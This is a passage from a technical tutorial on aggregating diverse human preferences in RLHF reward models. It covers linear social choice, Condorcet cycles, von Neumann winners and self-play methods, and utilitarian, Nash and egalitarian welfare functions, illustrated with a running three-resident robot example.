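So far, the reward function could give each trajectory any number. In practice, a reward model also has to score trajectories nobody has labelled, so it computes rewards from their features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each trajectory has a list of features x, and its reward is θ·x, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight in θ. They argue that this captures an important part of practice, because a neural network's last layer often computes such a weighted sum.

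Requiring a reward to be linear severely restricts the rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three options whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A linear reward can put them in ascending or descending order, but it cannot produce the four rankings that put the middle option first or last.

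Ge and colleagues prove that in this setting the pooled fit can violate even Pareto optimality. Their construction is easier to follow with three passengers who judge a car by its speed and smoothness. Two passengers give these features weights of 1 and 4. The third gives them −1 and 0, and so simply wants the car to go slower. They compare three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Speed | Smoothness |
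|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

The first two passengers rank them P, Q, R and the third ranks them R, Q, P. The passengers therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced. The speeds of 2, 1 and 0 are also evenly spaced, so the fitted weights are about 0.47 for speed and zero for smoothness.

The passengers now also compare a near-copy of each trajectory. Each copy is 0.01 slower than its original, and the copy of R is also 0.005 smoother. All three passengers prefer the copy of R to R itself, the first two because they care so much about smoothness and the third because it is slower. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on speed, so it ranks the copy below R. The unanimous labels have little influence on the fit because the two trajectories are so similar. To predict those labels confidently, the model would need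 enormous weights, which would make its predictions on the disputed pairs much worse.

The same example violates pairwise majority consistency, because the first two passengers form a majority on every pair and a linear reward could produce their ranking. The theorem covers a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that correcting it does not affect the result.

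A more flexible reward model does not necessarily remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They explain that disagreement limits how large the weights can become. Within that limit, comparisons that are more common, or between trajectories with very different features, have more influence on the weights. The paper also shows that Pareto optimality holds for linear rewards when the feature differences between compared trajectories have equal length and point uniformly in all directions, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

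These worst-case results show that violations can occur, but not how often. The polynomial construction also needs more trajectories as the degree rises. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. Pareto optimality therefore matters more for three residents than for thousands of raters.

### The rule that Ge and colleagues propose

A natural fix is to train the linear reward on majority labels. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No linear rule that uses only which side has the majority can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their proof uses majority preferences that form a ranking no linear reward can produce. For any ranking the rule returns instead, there is a set of voters with the same majorities who unanimously disagree with part of it. The rule cannot detect their agreement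 because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, keeps track of unanimous pairs. It works as follows:

1. Count each option's majority wins, and list every pair on which all voters agree.
2. For first place, choose the option with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could rank first while respecting all the unanimous pairs.
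3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue down the ranking.

Each check is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of options. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks first any option that more than half of the voters put first, and moving the winning option up on a voter's ballot never makes it lose.

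The method assumes that a linear reward can represent each voter's own ranking. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that respects all the pairwise preferences on which voters are unanimous. The developer also has to know which pairs are unanimous, which takes repeated comparisons when labels are noisy. Ge and colleagues present their results as a framework for understanding such methods and do not claim to outperform existing ones.

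Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about individual rankings. They let each option's reward depart slightly from the linear formula and compute the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. These departures cannot be applied to new options, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each required comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of human preferences with separate labels for each annotator, its linear reward produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit. It was designed to reduce these violations, so the result does not show that people would prefer the resulting policy.

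### A defence of majority labels

Xiao and colleagues are more optimistic about existing practice. They ask why training on human feedback works well if it violates so many axioms, and suggest the reason is that companies usually have only one person label each pair, to save money. Every p(a, c) is then 1 or 0, so the standard fit already follows the Copeland rule. They prove that this fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first if one exists. It can still fail Pareto optimality, because the collected labels may form a cycle.

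This is weaker support for current practice than it may seem, because the "majority" on each pair is one person's label. Suppose the developer in the running example asks one randomly chosen agent about each pair, once. A is the Condorcet winner in 31% of the resulting datasets, B in 30% and C in 15%, and the other 24% contain a cycle. The fit follows the labels in each case, but the labels are a poor guide to what the three agents prefer.

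When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend fitting the reward to the majority label. They prove that this satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and two related majority axioms, assuming that each labeller has a complete ranking, that the data cover every pair, and that the reward function can give each option any value. Ge and colleagues' negative result for majority labels still holds because it applies under a different assumption, that the reward is linear.

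Xiao and colleagues name the cost of extra labels as the main limitation of their method. Label vectors already supply several labels for each comparison, so a developer who has them can take majorities without collecting more. The assumption of an unrestricted reward is harder to meet. Two driving episodes are rarely identical, and most pairs of trajectories never receive a label, so the reward model has to generalise. The guarantee does not cover trajectories the model has not seen.

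### When some pairs are more common than others

The Borda result assumed equally many comparisons of each pair. In practice, the system often draws trajectories from its current policy, as in Christiano and colleagues' training loop, and so compares common behaviour more often than rare behaviour. If it draws the two trajectories independently and produces trajectory c with probability μ(c), the same derivation gives a weighted count:

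score(a) = Σ μ(c) p(a, c), summed over all c, with p(a, a) = ½.

The pooled fit ranks each trajectory by its chance of winning against a random trajectory from the current policy. The ranking can therefore change during training even if no agent's preferences do. When A, B and C are equally common, A ranks first. Suppose the policy then learns to avoid C, while A and B remain equally common. Once C makes up less than about one trajectory in eight, A's advantage against C no longer outweighs its narrow loss to B, and B ranks first.

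Other sampling schemes may not correspond to any simple voting rule. For example, if the developer requests extra comparisons of A with B, B overtakes A once that pair is about 3.4 times as common as each other pair. According to Ge and colleagues, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia used uneven counts in 2020 to show that the pooled fit can contradict the pairwise majorities, even with an unrestricted reward.

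The Stanford chapter warns that annotation projects may oversample long or controversial outputs, and that different groups of annotators may label different pairs. Missing entries in the label vectors have the same effect as this second problem. If agent 3 skipped the comparisons of A with B, A's share of the pooled labels for that pair would rise from 49% to 73%.

A developer can correct for uneven label counts by giving each pair the same total weight in the fit. Taking one majority label per pair does this automatically. Either way, a pair with three labels has as much influence as one with three thousand, so errors in the rarely compared pairs matter more. Reweighting cannot supply labels for pairs that nobody compared.

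## What to do when majority preferences form a cycle

Majority voting may fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the three residents rank the robot's trajectories differently from the running example, as follows.

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If the three residents label without error, the vector for A over B is (+1, −1, +1), the vector for B over C is (+1, +1, −1), and the vector for C over A is (−1, +1, +1). A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the robot chooses, two of the residents prefer the same alternative. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

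Each resident's preferences are consistent, but a reward function that matched the majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The pooled fit gives all three trajectories the same reward, because each wins half of its comparisons. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, even though the labels divide 67 to 33.

In real data the counts are never exactly equal, and a tiny imbalance determines which option wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. The policy that maximises the pooled reward always chooses one option when one of the groups makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and a different option when that group makes up slightly more than a third.

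### Judgment aggregation

Christian List and Philip Pettit described a more general version of the problem in 2002. In judgment aggregation, a group accepts or rejects several logically connected propositions. Suppose three specialists judge whether a surgeon controlled the bleeding, whether the surgeon spared the nerve, and whether the operation succeeded, meaning that the surgeon did both. One specialist accepts all three propositions, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. The majority then holds that the surgeon controlled the bleeding and spared the nerve, but that the operation failed.

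List and Pettit proved that no rule can always avoid such results if it works for every combination of consistent individual judgments, counts all members equally, and decides each proposition in the same way, from the members' judgments on that proposition alone. In the residents' case, the propositions are "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", which cannot all be true.

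One way to avoid a cycle is to vote on some of the propositions and deduce the rest. This is reasonable for the operation, where success depends on the other two judgments, but in a cycle no comparison is more basic than the others. If the agents vote on A against B and B against C, and the third result is deduced, A wins. Deducing the result for a different pair makes B or C the winner.

A developer can break a cycle by accident. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that if one pair in a cycle is missing from the data, a reward model will fit a ranking to the remaining comparisons with no indication that a cycle exists. The winner then depends on which pair was left unlabeled.

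### Telling a cycle from noise

Noise also produces cycles. If the three majority votes were coin tosses, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles. The agents in the running example have no cycle in their true preferences, but with one label vector per pair, about 13% of datasets would contain a cycle.

A cycle requires three majorities, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for the narrowest one. Suppose two thirds of a large population support each link in the cycle. With about 100 independent labels per pair, there is roughly a 90% chance that all three majorities will pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. A developer who searches many trajectories for cycles should confirm any finding with fresh labels, because even 20 trajectories contain 1,140 triples, and some may appear to form cycles by chance.

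With three fixed agents, repeated labels again help to separate noise from real disagreement. If every agent repeats a consistent ranking and the majority still cycles, the cycle comes from real disagreement between the agents. If one agent's own labels form cycles, that agent is probably answering noisily, though some people may really have cyclic preferences.

The developer can also check whether a single Bradley-Terry reward fits the data. Under that model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, because the differences in returns cancel. For the residents' pooled labels, the sum is 2.08. A nonzero sum shows that a single Bradley-Terry reward fits badly, but it doesn't show that there is a cycle, since the sum is −0.22 in the original example, which has none.

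Evidence on how common cycles are in practice is indirect. Pásztor and colleagues used a dataset of chatbot answers that people had scored on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They fitted a reward model to each attribute and treated the models as voters. For 57% of prompts, the majority preferences among 20 answers contained at least one cycle. The reward models agreed with the human scores on only 59% to 78% of held-out pairs, so some cycles may come from fitting errors. The 57% also includes cycles among poor answers, which would not affect the choice of the best one.

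### The von Neumann winner

If every option loses to another, the developer can choose a lottery over options. Let M(a, b) be the share of agents who prefer a to b, minus the share who prefer b to a. For the three residents, the margins are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +⅓ | −⅓ |
| B | −⅓ | 0 | +⅓ |
| C | +⅓ | −⅓ | 0 |

Two candidate policies can be compared in a zero-sum game. Each policy draws a trajectory, the agents vote, and one policy gains the margin that the other loses. The players are policies that the developer might adopt, and the labelling agents only determine the payoffs through their votes. An equilibrium of this game therefore differs from an equilibrium between delivery companies that drive their own vehicles, where the companies are the players.

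The von Neumann winner is the lottery p with the best worst-case result:

p* = argmax over p of min over q of Σ p(a) q(b) M(a, b).

The two sides have the same options and opposite payoffs, so the value of the game is zero. The winning lottery must therefore have an expected margin of at least zero against every option:

- Against A: (p(C) − p(B)) / 3 ≥ 0.
- Against B: (p(A) − p(C)) / 3 ≥ 0.
- Against C: (p(B) − p(A)) / 3 ≥ 0.

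Together these give p(A) ≥ p(C) ≥ p(B) ≥ p(A), so each trajectory has probability one third.

When the three rankings have unequal support, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 40% of people rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rankings have 30% each. Then A wins with probability 0.4, B with 0.2 and C with 0.4. The largest group gets both its favourite and its least favourite more often than it would if support were evenly split.

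If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always selects it. Zhong and colleagues show that with one or two equally weighted agents who follow the Bradley-Terry model, this option also has the highest total return. That no longer holds with three agents. In the running example, the von Neumann winner of the pooled labels is B, although C has the highest total return.

Sampling errors can change the lottery abruptly. If C narrowly beats A, the lottery still gives C a substantial probability, but if A narrowly beats C instead, A is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Even if a developer uses the wrong lottery as a result, its expected margin of defeat in votes is no larger than the narrow margin between A and C.

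### Learning the lottery by self-play

A robot has too many possible trajectories to list in a table, so practical methods approximate the lottery by training. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses self-play preference optimisation (SPO), in which a single policy competes with itself. One policy is enough because two copies that start out identical and face mirror-image payoffs would make identical updates.

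The practical version of the method keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100. It compares each new trajectory with those in the queue, uses the average result as that trajectory's reward, and divides the reward equally among its steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards. Because the reward changes with the policy, the method can handle cycles that no fixed reward can represent.

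Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three simulated populations whose preferences were consistent within each population but formed cycles when combined. Across a range of population sizes, SPO came very close to the exact von Neumann winner, while a policy trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option. When they flipped labels at random, SPO matched the reward-model policy in some environments but was noticeably worse in others, perhaps because fitting a model averages out some of the noise.

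Their main guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. A learner that always switched to the best reply would go from A to C to B and back to A, and only on average would it choose each option one third of the time. Similarly, when they trained a simulated four-legged robot on circular preferences about where it should finish, its finishing positions moved around full circles over the course of training. A developer who keeps only the last policy may therefore get one point on the circle instead of the lottery.

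Nash learning from human feedback addresses this problem. Munos and colleagues first train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this probability does not depend on which pairs were common in training, unlike the pooled reward in the previous section. They then add a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the policy before training. Each update has two steps:

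1. Form an opponent m by mixing the current policy π with the reference: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. Make the new policy proportional to m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m)), where P(y ≻ m) is the probability that answer y beats one drawn from m.

With suitable step sizes, the last policy itself approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. After T updates, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). Halving the penalty weight τ brings the equilibrium closer to the von Neumann winner but makes this bound four times as large. The proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

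Munos and colleagues also trained neural networks to summarise text and had a large language model judge the results. The best version beat a conventionally trained model in 59.8% of comparisons, while the version trained by pure self-play won 48.9%. They say they did not intend the experiment to show that one approach is better, because the quality of the underlying reward and preference models also affects the results.

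*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adapted self-play to language models with a simpler update called SPPO. SPPO raises an answer's log-probability in proportion to how far its estimated win rate exceeds one half. In the paper's tests, it increased an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo to 38.8%. This is evidence that the model's answers improved, but we can't tell from a win rate against one fixed opponent whether a policy handles cycles. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), also accounts for how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers are.

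### Working from a fixed set of labels

Self-play needs new comparisons during training, from people or from a preference model. Zhong and colleagues instead start from a fixed dataset that records who gave each label. For each pair of options, their method works as follows:

1. Compute each agent's margin separately, using zero if that agent never compared the pair.
2. Average the margins with equal weights, so that an agent who labelled more pairs does not count for more.
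3. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty, which depends on the agent with the fewest labels for that pair.

They then compute the best worst-case lottery from these pessimistic margins. With three agents, three options, one starting state and 95% confidence, the allowance is about √(15.4 / n), where n is the smallest number of labels from any agent. Each agent has to compare a pair 139 times before the allowance falls below the residents' margin of one third.

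Uneven data can change the lottery even if the estimated margins stay the same. For example, if the allowance is one third for A against B and zero for the other two pairs, the residents' lottery shifts from equal probabilities to one half for A and one quarter each for B and C.

Zhong and colleagues prove that if the data cover the relevant pairs, no other lottery can beat the resulting lottery by more than a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per agent. This margin grows with the number of options. The method also needs a table of the options, so it can't be used on most sets of full trajectories.

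Zhong and colleagues' simulation had three options and two agents, one of whom supplied twice as many labels. Their method's error fell towards zero as the data grew, while pooling all labels left a persistent gap. However, both agents followed the Bradley-Terry model, and they show that two such agents with equal weight cannot produce a cycle. The experiment therefore supports weighting agents equally, but doesn't test the method on cyclic preferences.

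### Objections to randomising

Pásztor and colleagues object that a random policy may be unsuitable where people need consistent, reliable behaviour. Three residents who live with a robot for years may accept a lottery because each gets a turn. A lottery is harder to defend for a one-time decision, since one of them will get their last choice with no later turn to make up for it.

The lottery can also be worse for everyone than a trajectory it never chooses. Suppose each resident's returns from their first, second and third choices are 10, 9 and 0, and a fourth trajectory, D, gives each of them 7. D loses to A, B and C by two votes to one, so the von Neumann winner never chooses it. But the lottery gives each resident 6.3 on average, so all three would rather have D. The guarantee covers votes between the individual trajectories that the two sides draw, not a vote between D and the lottery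 itself.

### Taking turns

Pásztor and colleagues propose a Stackelberg game, in which two policies move in sequence. The leader gives an answer, and the follower sees it and tries to give one that voters prefer. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, neither needs to randomise. The leader picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, and the follower picks one that beats it. In the population split 40–30–30, the leader chooses A. With an even split, all three options are equally good for the leader.

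The follower is useful when one person can reject an answer and ask for another. If that person's favourite is equally likely to be any of the three options, two independent draws from the equal lottery include it 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. A leader and follower include it 67% of the time after two answers and always after three, because the follower moves around the cycle instead of repeating an option. Asking again is possible with summaries or previews of a plan, but not with a robot that has already carried out its first choice.

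In a test on a language model with half a billion parameters, the five attribute models served as voters. The leader's answers won 50.3% of comparisons against those of a model trained by Nash learning. The follower's answers beat the Nash model's 59.4% of the time and the leader's 60.5% of the time. The follower revises an existing answer, but a second attempt alone does not explain its gain, because when the Nash model revised its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time. However, the same preference model that guided the training also judged these comparisons.

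Two outside benchmarks gave mixed results for an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers, the model scored 8.8% before this training; afterward, the leader scored 35.0% and the follower 44.6%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the leader scored 71.7% and the follower only 61.9%. The starting model's IFEval score also fell, from 67.5% to 59.9%, when it was asked to revise an answer, so the longer prompt may account for much of the follower's lower score.

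## Keeping one reward model for each agent and choosing a welfare function

Majority voting never chooses trajectory D from the last section, although D's total return for the three residents is 21 and the totals for A, B and C are each 19. To notice this, a developer needs to keep the residents' labels separate and fit a reward function to each set, which gives an estimate of how much each resident gains or loses. The developer can then decide how to weigh one resident's gain against another's loss.

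Training on pooled labels also weighs gains against losses, but nobody chooses the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares the resulting policy with one that maximises total welfare. Suppose the developer gives slightly more weight to one source of labels and retrains. Total welfare may rise or fall depending on which source gets the extra weight, and at the pooled solution these effects only have to cancel on average. If the weights maximised total welfare, each effect would be zero, because otherwise changing the weights would raise the total.

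### Three welfare functions

Let Vₘ(π) be agent m's expected return under policy π. Zhong and colleagues study three welfare functions:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average, (V₁ + … + V_M) / M.
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean, (V₁ × … × V_M)^(1/M).
- Egalitarian welfare is the smallest of the values.

With a fixed number of agents, the average and the sum give the same choice, as do the geometric mean and the product.

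| Trajectory | Returns | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 36 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 9 | 11 | 9 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule chooses C and the other two choose B. None of them chooses A, which the pooled fit ranked first.

All three belong to one family, the p-means:

W(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + v_Mᵖ) / M)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

Setting p = 1 gives the average, the limit p → 0 gives the geometric mean, and p → −∞ gives the minimum. Lower values of p put more weight on the agents who are worse off. In the running example, C is best when p is above about 0.81, and B is best for every lower value.

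In the first section's example, half the population valued three options at 1, ½ and 0, the other half valued them in reverse, and pooled labels could not identify the compromise. With a separate reward for each half, the products of the two rewards are 0, ¼ and 0 and the minima are 0, ½ and 0, so the Nash and egalitarian rules both select the compromise. The utilitarian rule does not, because all three sums equal 1. Separate rewards are therefore enough only if the welfare function also depends on how the total is divided.

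Even then, a coin toss between the two extremes gives each party ½ on average, and it scores the same as the compromise under all three rules. Zhong and colleagues avoid this tie by considering only deterministic policies in this part of their work.

### Averages over episodes

Randomising can improve the egalitarian result in the running example. A policy that produces B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time gives each of the three agents an expected return of 3.2, compared with a minimum of 3 from B alone. No other mixture has a higher minimum. The Nash rule still ranks B alone highest.

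However, agent 3 gets nothing in one episode out of five. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to handle this. The developer can average each agent's returns over episodes and then apply the welfare function, which gives 3.2 here. Or the developer can apply the welfare function to each episode and average the results, which gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, less than B alone. The paper recommends averaging first when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate, and scoring each episode when a single run matters most. A household robot could fit the first description, since later days can make up for a bad one, but a surgical robot fits the second.

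### Fitting separate rewards to scarce labels

The simplest way to get a reward for each agent is to fit a Bradley-Terry model to only that agent's entries in the label vectors. This needs a lot of labels from each agent. Zhong and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that the agents' rewards have a common structure.

They start with a linear reward for agent m, taking action a in state s:

Rₘ(s, a) = θₘ · φ(s, a) + C₀.

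Here φ(s, a) is a known list of d features, which could come from a pretrained neural network, θₘ contains agent m's weights, and C₀ is a constant that keeps all rewards positive. The weights are assumed to have the form θₘ = Uαₘ, where U is a matrix with d rows and only r columns. All agents share U, and each has its own r numbers in αₘ. For example, a robot's hundred features might affect the residents only through noise and speed, which each resident weighs differently. The fitting program estimates U and all the αₘ together by maximising the likelihood of everyone's labels.

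With 100 features, two shared dimensions and 1,000 agents, this model has 2,200 parameters, compared with 100,000 for separate fits. With three agents, it has 206 instead of 300.

If each agent labels n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every agent satisfies

‖θ̂ₘ − θₘ‖ ≲ √( (1/n) [ r² + (d r² log d) / M + log(M/δ) ] ).

The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The norm on the left gives more weight to feature differences that were common in agent m's comparisons. On the right, r² comes from estimating the agent's own coefficients, and the middle term comes from learning the shared matrix, divided among M agents. The logarithm is there so that the bound holds for all the agents at once. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons from each agent.

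Sharing helps mainly when there are many agents. With 100 features, two dimensions and 95% confidence, the bracket is about 16 for 1,000 agents and about 620 for three, compared with roughly d, or 100, for a separate fit. The comparison is rough because the constants are unknown, but the theorem gives little reason to expect sharing to help three residents.

The guarantee also requires each agent to supply many more than d comparisons, even though the bound can be much smaller than d/n. The agents' coefficients must also vary substantially in each of the r dimensions. If 999 residents of a building care only about speed and noise, and one needs the robot to keep corridors clear for a wheelchair, the data contain very little information about the third dimension, so the guarantee fails for that resident.

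### Choosing a policy from uncertain rewards

The estimated rewards may be badly wrong for behaviour that few comparisons covered. Zhong and colleagues therefore choose the policy cautiously:

1. Around each estimate θ̂ₘ, draw a confidence set of weights that the labels have not ruled out, using the error bound as its radius.
2. For each policy π, compute its welfare under the least favourable combination of weights from these sets.
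3. Choose the policy for which this pessimistic welfare is highest.

In symbols, the chosen policy π̂ maximises

Ĵ(π) = min W(V₁(π), …, V_M(π)),

where the minimum runs over all weights in the confidence sets.

Suppose the returns in the running example are certain except for agent 3's return from C, which could be between 7 and 11. C's pessimistic total is then 9, so the utilitarian rule chooses B, whose total is 10. Large gaps are hard to measure, as the first section showed, so pessimism can often disadvantage an option that one agent values very highly.

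If J is the true welfare and π* the best deterministic policy, the loss satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ C* √( (1/n) [ r² + (d r² log d) / M + log(M/δ) ] ).

The new factor C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. It is the worst value over all agents, so one agent with badly chosen comparisons can weaken the guarantee for everyone. The data need not cover bad policies well, because pessimism discourages choosing a policy whose value is uncertain. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of C√(r/n) on every problem where the coverage factor is at most C.

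The upper bound has the same form for all three welfare functions, so the amount of data needed gives little reason to prefer one. The constant hidden in the bound still matters for Nash welfare, because the geometric mean changes steeply when an agent's value is close to zero. The constant C₀ prevents this, with a side effect described below.

For Nash welfare, they also show that the learned policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other deterministic policy can raise one agent's value by more than a fraction τ without lowering another's. The bound on τ contains an extra factor of M, the number of agents, so it weakens as M grows.

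An appendix extends the method to whole trajectories. The bound keeps the same general form, with a slightly different logarithmic term. This version requires the developer to know how likely the environment is to move from one state to another, which is realistic for a simulator but less so for a home.

A simulation of the Nash version had 24 parties, 24 features and three shared dimensions. The parties formed three clusters with different preferences, and half of them supplied twice as many labels as the rest. The joint method lost less Nash welfare than separate fits at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Pooling the labels lost a lot of Nash welfare even with the most data, including when all parties had equal total weight, so the main problem was that pooling ignores which party gave each label, not the uneven label counts. The joint method's policies also did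 better than the pooled ones on utilitarian and egalitarian welfare. These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, and the simulation was built to satisfy them.

### Clusters and unknown groups

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows the shared representation to be nonlinear, for example the lower layers of a neural network. A new agent can reuse this representation and supply only enough labels to fit a short list of personal weights.

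They also propose sorting the agents into K clusters by fitting K reward functions and assigning each agent to the one that best explains its labels. In the running example, two clusters would put agents 1 and 2 together and leave agent 3 alone. More clusters fit individual differences better but leave fewer labels for each reward function. Halving the proven error bound takes about 16 times as many labels with clustering, compared with four times for individual rewards.

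Their experiment used comparisons of text summaries from the five most active annotators in a public dataset, with 5,373 training comparisons each. With an 8-billion-parameter model, fitting a reward to each annotator or to each of two clusters of annotators predicted their choices significantly better than fitting one pooled reward. This required retraining the network's upper layers, since fitting only a final linear layer worked less well.

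To combine the rewards, Park and colleagues use a different family of welfare functions:

Agg_α(r₁, …, r_N) = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ) ).

At α = 0 the formula becomes the average, and as α → −∞ it becomes the minimum. They derive this family of formulas from axioms such as treating all agents alike and ignoring agents who are indifferent. They apply the formula to each trajectory before averaging over trajectories, so the 80–20 mixture of B and A is never better than B under this rule. In the running example, the choice moves from C to B once α falls below about −0.05. They tested the formula on scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence, not on the rewards of different people, and they report sample outputs without measuring whether anyone was better off.

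The data do not always show which group a labeller belongs to. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model cannot adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They fit a mixture of reward models with an alternating procedure like Dawid and Skene's, but estimate group membership instead of right answers. They train the policy to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. Their experiments cover two language models and a robot navigation task.

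Under this rule, a group's size has no effect on its influence. This protects small minorities, but it also makes grouping errors harmful. If the program mistakes a few careless labellers for a group with unusual preferences, and that group has the lowest estimated reward, training will optimize the policy for a reward estimated mostly from noise. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the parties and their equal weights as given, so someone must decide who counts as a party before their method is applied.

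Later work mostly extends these methods or makes them more efficient. Zhong and colleagues report that Lee, Sun and Liu (2026) replace fixed parties with preferences that depend on a user's circumstances, and that Xiong and Singh (2025) optimise nonlinear welfare functions more efficiently. *MPO* (2025) combines policies already trained for different preferences, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one from scratch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) supports methods that make the aggregation rule explicit but notes that some of their links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice. Agents may gain by exaggerating their preferences under these rules, as they may under voting.

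### Moving one agent's zero point

A more basic problem is that even unlimited honest labels would not determine the egalitarian choice. As the first section showed, adding 10 to all of agent 3's returns moves that choice from B to A without changing any label frequencies. The table below gives the results for all three rules.

| Trajectory | Returns | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
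| A | 4, 4, 10 | 18 | 160 | 4 |
| B | 3, 3, 14 | 20 | 126 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 19 | 21 | 19 | 1 |

The Nash rule also switches to A, agent 3's least favourite, while the utilitarian rule still chooses C. Changing the egalitarian choice takes a shift of just over 3, and changing the Nash choice takes about 5.2. Both rules help whoever appears badly off, and agent 3 no longer does after the shift.

Zhong and colleagues set the zero points by giving every agent the same constant C₀. They acknowledge that C₀ cancels out of all comparisons but can still change which policy is best. In the running example, adding 10 to everyone's returns gives products of 1,960 for A, 2,366 for B and 2,299 for C, so the Nash rule chooses B. Adding 20 gives 11,520, 12,696 and 12,789, so the rule chooses C. With a large enough constant, the Nash rule always favours the policy with the highest sum. A developer who sets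 C₀ high to keep all rewards positive could therefore end up with nearly utilitarian choices without intending to.

The rule of Park and colleagues satisfies an axiom called translation independence, but this guarantees only that its choice stays the same when the same constant is added to every agent's rewards. With α = −1, the rule picks B from the original table and A after the shift to agent 3's rewards.

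### Changing one agent's unit

Adding a constant to an agent's returns doesn't change which option has the highest utilitarian welfare, but rescaling them can. If the developer multiplies agent 3's returns by k before summing, C has the highest total when k is above 0.8, B when k is between 0.5 and 0.8, and A when k is below 0.5. If agent 3's labels are only a little less noisy than the others', its returns look larger than they should, and correcting for that could change the policy.

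*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that a group must rank lotteries by the sum of its members' utilities if the members and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, the group treats everyone symmetrically, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The egalitarian preference for the 80–20 mixture violates the condition that the group follow expected utility, because such a group can't rank a mixture above both of the outcomes it mixes. People who think a lottery can be fairer than either certain outcome will reject that condition.

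Even if one accepts the theorem, it does not supply units for comparing different people's utilities. A person's choices between lotteries determine their utility only up to a zero point and a scale. To treat people symmetrically, the developer therefore has to decide what counts as an equal gain for two of them.

One common approach is to standardise each agent's returns to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A, B and C are equally common, the totals become 0.96 for A, 0.44 for B and −1.41 for C. The utilitarian choice changes from C to A, and C drops to last place. Rewards fitted to simulated labels like those of Zhang and colleagues would already reflect this standardisation.

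The table shows which changes can affect each rule's choice.

| Change to the returns | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian | Park and colleagues, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant for one agent | No effect | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply one agent's returns | Can change | No effect | Can change | Can change |
| Add the same constant for all | No effect | Can change | No effect | No effect |
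| Multiply everyone's returns equally | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can change |

Within the p-mean family, only the utilitarian rule survives a separate shift for each agent, and only the Nash rule survives separate rescaling.

### Fixing the zero point and the unit

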